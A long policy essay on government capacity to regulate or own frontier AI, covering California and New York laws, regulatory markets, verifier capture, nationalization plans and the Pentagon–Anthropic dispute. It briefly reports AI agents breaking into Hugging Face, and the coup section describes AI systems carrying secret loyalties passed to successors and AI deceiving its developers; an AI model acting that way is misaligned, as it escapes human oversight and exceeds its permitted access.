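The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, wanted developers to manage catastrophic risks before they released a model. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to set up safety programmes before training and then assess the model's risks, subject to outside audits. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen them. In an earlier version of the bill, the division's duties included reviewing developers' annual certification reports, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

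The state could also have sued for large penalties before any harm occurred if a company's precautions did not give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. Such enforcement requires officials to judge whether safety measures are adequate.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's technological lead. Anthropic (2024) was more sympathetic. In a letter of 23 July, it agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it refused to support the bill unless legislators removed the new division and most of the provisions for enforcing it before harm occurred.

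Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew what worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. Officials would probably do worse, since the proposed agencies lacked "firsthand experience developing frontier models". Anthropic added that the division might harm start-ups or innovation "depending on its opinions or political agenda". This last concern is about the state's aims, so better training would not remove it.

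Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each company would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, courts would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

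Legislators accepted much of this in August. They removed the division from the bill and narrowed enforcement before harm occurred, though the attorney general could still seek court orders at that stage. They moved some of the division's powers to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would have housed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and could set binding requirements for private auditors. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Others still opposed the bill. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter from members of Congress who welcomed the changes but still saw substantial problems.

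Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Anthropic's doubts about state officials had already changed the bill's text, but the veto does not show that Newsom shared them, since his criticisms were mainly about the bill's scope.

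Removing the division reduced the chance that inexperienced officials would impose bad rules, but it also removed an office whose staff would have gained experience. In its August letter, Anthropic suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were clearer. A division created in 2024 could have used those years to prepare. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. That is close to the limit Anthropic had proposed two years earlier.

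### What the later laws require of the state

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped most of SB 1047's divisive provisions. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it, citing the lessons of the earlier bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. It requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar and differs mainly in what the state does with the information.

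| Law | What developers must do | What the state must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 before the August amendments | Adopt precautions that give reasonable assurance against catastrophe | Write guidance, judge precautions in advance and sue before harm |
| SB 1047 after the amendments | Publish a safety plan, take reasonable care and undergo audits | Set requirements for auditors, seek court orders and judge care mainly after harm |
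| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Receive and understand reports, detect false statements and protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | Do much the same, but faster, and run a new office that assesses developers |

Anthropic asked California in 2024 to lengthen SB 1047's deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, and SB 53 allows 15 days. New York kept the 72-hour deadline. It also put its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which gives a few officials a permanent reason to study frontier developers. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters.

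Disclosure demands the least of a government, which needs enough legal authority to make companies publish and enough investigators to catch those that lie. But the government learns little unless someone can judge whether the published plans are good. Winter and Bullock rely partly on academics and civil society for this, and they doubt that state governments can securely handle the more detailed reports that a federal agency might collect. SB 53's whistleblower rules could fill some gaps, though they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks.

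Licensing, in which a company needs permission before it trains or releases a model, requires the most skill from government. Officials must recognise dangers before the public does, decide quickly enough that the law's main effect is not delay, and refuse permission to powerful companies. They must also keep applications secret, because these would contain information worth stealing. A government that only wants to slow AI could manage with less skill, as Grace argued, but it would then be using licences to delay models rather than to test their safety.

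Liability moves the hard judgement from regulators to courts, which must work out what caused a disaster and whether the developer was careless, but only after it happens. Companies then have an incentive to use what they know, which is why Anthropic favoured this approach. But courts cannot compensate anyone for human extinction, and the incentive weakens whenever the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and removes a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage. It is worth $10 billion to society, but it saves a company with only $100 billion to lose an expected $1 billion, so the company does better by taking the risk.

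### Private regulators with public licences

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed another way round the shortage of public expertise. They have revised it several times since. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments are slow to turn legal goals into technical requirements, so they leave the details to standards bodies. They add that many of the decisions these bodies make are political, but the engineers on their committees mostly work for the companies that will adopt the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that one international body had published by summer 2022, and had to agree not to share them.

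In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants, and private organizations develop ways to achieve it and apply for licences to regulate. Every AI company must hire a licensed regulator, which can set requirements, monitor compliance and impose penalties. Companies may choose the cheapest or most convenient regulator, but in theory they cannot choose a lax one, because every regulator must achieve the government's outcome to keep its licence. Competition should attract investors and engineers who would never join a public agency.

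Hadfield and Clark consider a model that could help someone make biological weapons. In their example, the government announces a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts decides which applicants for a licence can give "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel relies largely on its own judgement at first, then replaces it with more specific tests as it learns.

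The system works best when the government can measure outcomes. For self-driving cars, it can count accidents and revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many. Catastrophes are too rare to count in this way. Suppose one private regulator allows its clients a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, while another keeps the risk to 0.1%. The careless one has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years, compared with 99.5% for the careful one. The government can therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about which regulator it has licensed. It has to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires the kind of expertise it was trying to do without.

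Hadfield and Clark accept that governments need technical expertise to evaluate private regulators, and that the threat of losing a licence must be credible. If only two organizations can test frontier models, the government may not dare to revoke the licence of either. Judging a handful of regulators still takes fewer experts than designing every test, so their approach reduces the need for public expertise, provided there are enough private regulators to compete.

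China gives some reason to doubt that governments must leave technical detail to a market. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires developers of generative AI to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The state quickly turned a broad law into numerical requirements. However, testing whether a model refuses listed questions is much easier than testing whether it would resist human control.

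### Who verifies the verifiers

American legislators have started to adopt a more modest version of the idea, in which independent verification organizations examine AI systems against set criteria but lack the wide powers of Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. California's SB 813 is the first state framework for designating these organizations. A January version of the bill would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026), but legislators dropped it, as they had dropped SB 1047's division. Under the law that Newsom approved in September, the existing Government Operations Agency designates the organizations.

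California's SB 813 provides for a supervisor of evaluators but does not require any developer to be evaluated. Illinois's law requires large frontier developers to have annual audits from 2028 by competent, financially independent auditors, but Kalkar and colleagues find that it names no authority to designate the auditors. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would combine required evaluations with supervision of the evaluators, through assessments every six months by organizations that the Commerce Department licenses.

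Another federal draft would put CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier AI, in charge of licensing. It would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection would encourage organizations to enter a risky new business, but it would remove one of the few penalties for careless work, and CAISI would have to detect such work itself.

Even skilled verifiers can be captured. Regulatory capture rarely requires bribes. An agency may depend on the companies it regulates for information, hire their former employees and come to share their view of what is reasonable. The same can happen to private verifiers, which may also depend on those companies for income. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. If one agency would not give the top rating, a bank could go to another that would. The rating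 agencies had government recognition and plenty of financial expertise, yet many of their ratings were badly wrong.

AI evaluation already has some of these features. Developers usually choose their evaluators and decide how much the evaluators may see. Kalkar and colleagues report that the small pool of qualified people overlaps heavily with company staff. Hadfield and Clark note that Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, had both worked at OpenAI. That experience may be why they were good at their jobs, and it does not show that either was biased. But if most evaluators have learned from the same few companies, they may overlook the same dangers.

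In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This should improve the tests, but Kalkar and colleagues worry that it makes evaluators more dependent on the companies, and say disputes have already arisen over publishing the findings. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they have a stake in the issue, but the comparison with credit ratings does not depend on their motives.

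The most direct remedy is to stop companies from choosing who examines them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each case. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar fund, financed by compulsory fees, and would bar verifiers from selling advice to the companies they examine. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and pays for its work through a compulsory levy.

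These reforms deal with money better than with knowledge. The clearinghouse would still have to recognise a good evaluation, and Kalkar and colleagues say there are not yet agreed criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. They suggest starting with what officials can check now, such as relevant expertise and conflicts of interest, and requiring proven methods as these develop. Officials would also need information. When Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data on an automated system, the agency relied on an outside developer and could not give complete and timely answers.

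Kalkar and colleagues think an independent nonprofit might supervise verifiers better than a government agency, because it could pay higher salaries and would be less affected by changes of administration. It would still need the backing of a law, since a nonprofit cannot by itself compel an AI company to pay fees, open its records or withdraw a model that fails.

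## The case for government-led or government-owned AI development

Some people think that regulation gives the state too little control over frontier AI, however good the regulators are, so they want the government to direct its development or own some of the companies. The best-known argument for this comes from someone with a low opinion of government.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US would start a national programme, which he called "The Project", to build superintelligence. It might not involve literal nationalization. In his scenario, AI companies and cloud providers would merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with the government, and the Defense Department might deal with them much as it deals with Boeing. Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few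 hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

Because model weights are so valuable, he expects China to make stealing them a top priority for its spies. Preventing this would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in rooms designed for classified material, and physical protection for data centres. He thinks a company probably cannot do all this without the intelligence agencies. If it fails, the thief gets a copy of the superintelligence and decides how carefully to use it, however cautious the company is.

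This is a strong reason for government protection but a weaker one for government control. Karnofsky and Anthropic also want the state's help with security, but neither concludes that the state should direct the research. A defence contractor can follow military secrecy rules and remain a private company.

Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive or nonprofit board should command superintelligence. If it is the most powerful weapon in existence, the head of the leading company might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that laws, courts and elections have restrained the US government for centuries, whereas the special governance of AI companies failed the first time it was tested. He also mentions that generals may refuse illegal orders. But he notes elsewhere that a chief executive planning a coup would not need employees' cooperation, since AI would have replaced most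 of them. A president could likewise stop needing the army's cooperation, so the long record of these institutions may be a poor guide to how well they would restrain a president who controls superintelligence.

He argues that a merged project would be safer because it would face less pressure to race. Suppose three American companies are within a month of each other, and all are about six months ahead of China. Any one of them can pause for about a month before an American rival passes it, but a merged project could pause for nearly six months before China caught up. This only works if the model weights are secure, because the United States would lose its lead if they were stolen.

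Aschenbrenner thinks regulation might be appropriate if AI advanced slowly. But he expects AI systems to automate AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. At that speed, AI would advance during a three-month safety review as much as it used to in two and a half years. In his example, safety measurements are ambiguous and officials must decide whether to delay training by three months, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. No standard written in advance would settle this decision, and an ordinary safety regulator might not see the intelligence reports. Anyone who expects slower progress has much less reason to give up on regulation.

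Someone can support The Project while expecting the government to do badly, provided they are pessimistic enough about the alternatives. Aschenbrenner writes that he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in industry. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as he thinks it was with Covid-19 and at first with the atomic bomb, but he argues that the alternatives are worse. In the first section's worked example, nationalization gave a 0.05 chance of a good outcome under an incompetent government and 0.60 under a competent one. If companies and regulation each offered only a 0.10 chance, nationalization would be the best choice whenever the government had more than about a 9% chance of being competent.

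Aschenbrenner also insists that he is mainly forecasting that the government will take charge, whether or not it should. If he is right, the most useful question is how to make the project competent, and he complains that almost nobody is working on it. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls the forecast "performative", arguing that describing AI as a national security matter encourages people to treat it as one, which makes a dangerous race more likely. Both could be right, since a forecast may come true partly because powerful people believe it. Aschenbrenner also invests in AI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted, so he has a financial interest in how others see its future.

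### Two plans for a national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal its top recommendation. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), as MeriTalk reported. The model was the secret wartime programme that built the first nuclear bomb (Washington Times, 2024). Leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The Commission did not propose that officials build AI themselves.

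The proposal implies that the companies needed more long-term public money and that the government needed a programme big enough to beat China. The Commission gave no specific investment strategy. It also wanted a lead for a different reason than Aschenbrenner, who hoped to use part of that lead to slow down and solve safety problems. The Commission's plan was dedicated to racing, which closely fits Karnofsky's 2023 worry that governments were too focused on getting ahead of other countries.

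In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris looked much more closely at whether a national project could work. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers and people at leading AI companies.

They concluded that the companies were badly exposed to sabotage and theft. They visited a data centre with former special forces operators, who identified an attack costing at most $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion site for at least six months. Company insiders told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights, and that executives at some companies had shut down researchers' calls for better security. Many insiders also doubted that their leaders would act on signs that an AI system was deceiving them.

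Their interviewees were hardly more impressed by the government. One former researcher said that officials did not really know what was happening inside the companies. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists, including some in government, thought it would run such a project poorly from day to day. Frontier AI requires people and money to move faster than the government can move them. Security clearances take too long, and Congress often freezes budgets at the start of the year. Large cloud companies also expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending.

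Harris and Harris therefore recommend a partnership. Companies would build the AI, and their investors would earn returns from models that the project could safely sell. The government would supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command. It would also pay for these functions, since investors have little reason to. If one department had to oversee the project, Harris and Harris would probably choose the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear nonproliferation.

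Harris and Harris trust the state to guard the project but not to manage it, a distinction that a single estimate of government competence would miss. But guarding it would be hard too. Many essential data-centre parts come from China, and public ownership would not change that. Teams studying whether they could upgrade existing sites to the necessary standard had tentatively concluded that they could not. Harris and Harris also want the project to disrupt China's AI programme, which they admit could lead to escalation. Their evidence is hard to check because most interviewees are anonymous and much of the detail is redacted.

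### Soft nationalization

The research group Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that a single national project was unlikely. Some of the AI companies were worth more than a trillion dollars, so taking them over would cause enormous legal and political fights. It would also remove the competition that many policymakers credit for America's lead. The group instead expected "soft nationalization", in which the government would gradually add controls as its national security concerns grew and take full ownership only as a last resort.

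This was a prediction, not a recommendation. The group listed thirteen sets of policy levers, which it arranged in four areas.

| Area | A mild lever | A strong lever |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Permanent government liaisons inside companies | Merging key AI teams into a federal agency |
| Operations | Companies report large training runs | The state decides who gets computing power |
| Security | Required cybersecurity practices | Travel limits for researchers and classified research |
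| Ownership | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company |

Some of the stronger forms of government control have precedents. During the financial crisis, the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and in 2009 it acquired a majority stake in General Motors.

The mild levers are ordinary regulation; a reporting rule, for example, hardly counts as nationalization of any kind. The term is more useful for combinations of levers. In one of the group's hypothetical scenarios, evidence of Chinese drone swarms in 2029 leads the US to require security clearances, put its own representatives on company boards and restrict who may own advanced chips. The companies remain legally private but lose much of their independence.

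Gradual control suits a government of uncertain competence because officials can learn from a small liaison office, and fix its mistakes, before they try to appoint executives. But the public may never get to decide how much control the state should have. Several agencies could also end up with overlapping powers and nobody in charge, which would be dangerous in the kind of emergency Aschenbrenner describes.

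### The ownership proposals of 2026

In 2026, public ownership attracted many people who were more concerned about money and jobs than about superintelligence. In June, President Trump said he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes. He hoped that "the American public essentially becomes a partner", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Trump had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for the AI plan. Vice President Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

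Citing the Financial Times, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Sam Altman was floating the idea of leading AI companies giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy for welcoming government stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

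The 18 June bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a seven-member commission that would use the votes from the public's shares to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In an Associated Press interview published by Newsday (2026), Sanders suggested that Altman and Trump might merely want to "buy off the public" with 5% of the profits.

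The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. Senator Sanders estimated that value at $7 trillion, which would mean paying out $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Since the public would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in total dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

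In August 2026, Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argued for nationalization in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Aschenbrenner thinks AI will be too powerful to leave to companies, while Schneier and Sanders think it may be too unprofitable for companies to sustain, though still useful to the public. They propose that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should turn their research into national laboratories, and local or regional bodies should run the data centres like water or electricity utilities.

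Schneier and Sanders consider AGI a "fanciful" goal and want the laboratories to make AI more useful instead. They also want to set pay at civil service levels, which might drive away the staff who made the companies worth rescuing. Investors have not abandoned Anthropic so far, as its November share sale showed.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argued for government ownership without waiting for a market failure. In October, he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. This position combines Aschenbrenner's view of the technology with the senator's distrust of its owners.

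### What each motive requires of the state

These proposals have at least four motives, and each requires the government to be good at something different.

| Motive | What the government must do well | Would owning shares achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect weights and data centres, vet staff and catch spies | No |
| Safety | Judge unclear evidence quickly and stop work it values | Only with control over training and release |
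| Democratic control | Use its power for the public and not for the party in office | Partly, if the shares carry votes |
| Sharing wealth | Collect money and pay it out | Yes, but a tax could do the same |

The US government already collects taxes and sends payments to millions of people, so it would need few new abilities to share wealth well, and it could do so without being able to tell whether a model is safe. Dario Amodei has suggested that taxes on relevant companies could fund a basic income, which would not require the public to own any shares.

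The motives can also conflict. If blocking a dangerous model reduced a company's value by $100 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion, while one that owned half would lose $50 billion. The senator's commission would face this conflict because, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, its members would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, along with worker welfare, fair competition and environmental sustainability.

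Democratic control may be hard to reconcile with security. Schneier and Sanders want the most important AI models to be open and transparent, while Aschenbrenner wants to keep them in guarded buildings. Harris and Harris see the same tension inside a secret project, where preventing leaks means telling few people about major decisions.

### Whether the government would act in time

In *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, Leicht doubts that the government would step in decisively at the right time. Aschenbrenner expects officials to act only once the evidence is frightening, and he thinks AI could go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year. Leicht argues that AI may seem too manageable to justify a takeover before that jump begins, and that there will be too little time for one once it has begun. Suppose a national project takes 18 months to set up and the jump takes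 12. To have the project ready before superintelligence, the government would have to commit at least six months before AI reached human level, when it would not yet have the evidence Aschenbrenner expects to persuade it.

Aschenbrenner accepts that a project launched at the last minute would be chaotic, but he relies on the government being able to change course suddenly, as he thinks it did in March 2020. But Congress can appropriate money much faster than anyone can merge rival companies and build secure data centres. Harris and Harris think some of the necessary work would take years. Soft nationalization is less vulnerable to Leicht's objection because it doesn't depend on one big decision, and early security rules would leave less to do in a crisis.

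Leicht also expects companies to respond to the threat of a takeover. If success brings spies and then nationalization, investors may stop funding AI companies, or the companies may hide their progress to avoid causing alarm. Anthropic's share sale suggests that investors are not yet worried, though perhaps only because few of them expect nationalization.

Concealment by companies is harder to rule out. Dozens of people in companies and in government told Harris and Harris that some companies' policy teams filter what officials learn. Harris and Harris propose letting officials talk directly to researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Their plan to let investors profit from the project would also give companies less reason to hide from it.

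### Objections to state ownership

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full nationalization and government stakes in AI companies. He argues that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, so companies would try to please politicians instead of customers. He also argues that a government with influence over AI models could censor what they tell people. He cites US Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The administration succeeded, so this example mainly supports doubts about the government's aims rather than its competence.

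In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) add that the government would be both regulator and shareholder, and might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the value of its own shares. They count more than 20 companies in which the administration has acquired stakes, without clear general authority from Congress. They also point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign of how officials could use their power over a company.

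Huddleston and DeHaven think Senator Sanders's bill would probably also violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. They think calling the transfer a tax would not change this. Schneier and Sanders's plan might largely avoid the problem, because the government could buy a failed company cheaply.

These objections are most persuasive against plans to share wealth, since, as Thierer says, broad taxes could do that without government ownership. They are weaker against the security argument, because neither piece explains how competition would keep model weights from a foreign intelligence service. Some people who fear AI would welcome slower innovation, but Aschenbrenner would not, because his plan depends on staying ahead of China.

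### One project or several

Aschenbrenner wants to combine Western efforts in one project, while Thierer sees competition between many developers as a safeguard. Theft is the clearest argument for a single project, since a spy needs to succeed only once. If each of three companies independently has a 30% chance of having its model weights stolen, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.7³). A single project would be less likely to suffer a theft even if its risk were 50%. It could also pause without worrying about domestic rivals.

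But if a single project adopts a mistaken theory of safety, no other Western developer can show that it is wrong. Its leaders would also have no domestic competitor to limit their power, and China might race harder in response. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, found it unclear whether centralizing would improve security or lengthen America's lead, but thought it was probably a bad idea because it would concentrate power. Nobody has tried such a project, so their conclusion is a judgement, and it depends partly on how likely the people in charge are to abuse their position, which better security would not change.

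### How the forecast stands

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to become sombre around 2026 or 2027, and The Project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. By early December 2026, neither a merged national project nor a federal stake in OpenAI or Anthropic had become public. A large secret project is unlikely, because the specialists Harris and Harris consulted agreed that nobody could hide its energy use.

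It is too early to call the forecast wrong. Suppose someone gave it an 80% chance of coming true and thought the project was equally likely to start in each month from October 2026 to December 2028. Two of those 27 months have passed without it starting, which should lower their estimate only to about 79%.

He expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI autonomously hacking critical systems, to help push officials into action. An early test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet by December the leading companies were still running their own research. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, so he could reasonably say that the kind of demonstration he meant has yet to happen.

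The government's actions so far are closer to the mild end of soft nationalization. Trump signed an order for voluntary vetting of new models and discussed taking stakes in AI companies, but the companies stayed in charge. Anthropic's move to the stock market may make The Project harder, because a government that wanted to buy the company would now have to compensate public shareholders as well as its founders and early investors.

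## The case against giving a capable state more power over AI

Some critics of government involvement worry most about a competent state. They think governments want AI largely for war, surveillance and control, so convincing officials that AI is powerful, or helping them use it skilfully, could increase the danger.

### Why officials might speed AI up

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that AI safety advocates are repeating an old mistake by telling governments that superintelligence is achievable and immensely powerful. They once told entrepreneurs the same thing, and some of those entrepreneurs set out to build superintelligence. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on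 AI safety at a conference and co-founded OpenAI months later.

Landau-Taylor thinks the US has responded to every powerful technology for a hundred years by organizing research for military use, and he expects it to do the same with AI. If so, strict regulation would move AI research from companies to the state, probably under the military and with many of the same researchers. The historical claim is roughly right for weapons, though the US renounced biological weapons in 1969 after developing them for about 25 years.

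He also thinks that delaying AI could do harm, because American government is becoming less competent and would handle the technology worse in ten years than now. But many supporters of a slowdown want the time for technical research on alignment, which could advance even while institutions decline. If the decline is real, a military AI programme might also be slow and badly run, and so accelerate AI less than he fears.

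Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics blogger, made a related argument in 2024 based more on incentives. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders or after its next election, so politicians gain little by preventing it and much more from better weapons, policing and propaganda. Organized groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions also lobby for rules that protect them from civilian AI. Tabarrok therefore expects governments to restrict the useful applications and rapidly develop the dangerous ones, as he thinks they did with nuclear technology.

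He doubts that skilful advocacy would prevent this. American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. By his account, oil, gas and highways later got exemptions that solar farms, wind farms and high-speed rail did not, so the law now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels.

The European Union's AI Act fits part of Tabarrok's prediction, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. But the exemption doesn't show that regulating companies causes governments to spend more on military AI. A government can regulate strictly and spend little, or do the reverse. Companies also do most of the basic research, so rules that slow them would probably slow the armed forces too, even if officials didn't want that. And it would be odd for officials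 who cared only about votes and weapons to appoint Paul Christiano, who worries about AI catastrophe, to the US AI Safety Institute.

### Defence without a powerful overseer

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, looks for protection that doesn't depend on any powerful authority. In 2023 he called his approach "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can mean defensive, decentralized or differential. He argues that freedom lasts longer where defending is easier than attacking, as in mountainous Switzerland. He therefore wants society to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as clean indoor air and rapid vaccines against engineered pandemics, more secure software, and tools for checking claims online.

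In nine polls, Buterin asked his followers whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolize it. Delay won every poll, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not a representative sample, but their answers show that distrust of a state monopoly can lead people to favour slowing AI.

Better vaccines and software would do little against a superintelligence that could find a way round them. In 2025 Buterin proposed a further safeguard that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so a government could not switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own army's running. This limits abuse,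 but capable governments would still have to make sure that every chip contained the mechanism.

### How AI could make a coup easier

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied the most extreme abuse of state power, using AI to seize control of a country. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to enforce orders, officials to administer them and workers to keep the economy going, and all of these people can refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed in August 1991 after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their consent.

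Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has an independent 50% chance of going along with it. The chance that all ten comply is about 0.1%. If obedient AI replaces eight of them, the chance that the remaining two comply is 25%. Real commanders watch each other and often join whichever side looks likely to win, so their choices are not independent. Still, replacing most of them leaves fewer people who could be the first to refuse.

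Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could replace people with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that everyone else trusts, and those systems might pass it on to the successors they help design. A small group could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons development. Both company executives and politicians could use the last two methods.

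They propose safeguards rather than concluding that governments should stay away from AI. They want military AI to obey the law rather than a single leader, and independent experts to check models for secret loyalties. They also want several groups to have access to the best systems, and developers to write rules against helping with coups into government contracts. In 2026, a dispute over contract terms showed how far the US government would go against a supplier that insisted on limits.

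### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use allowed intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

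In autumn 2025, the defence department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department considered the restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

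Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the department would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential. On the 26th, Amodei said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

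On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Toropin (2026) called the move unprecedented. The label had typically applied to suppliers linked to foreign opponents such as China. Yet on 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

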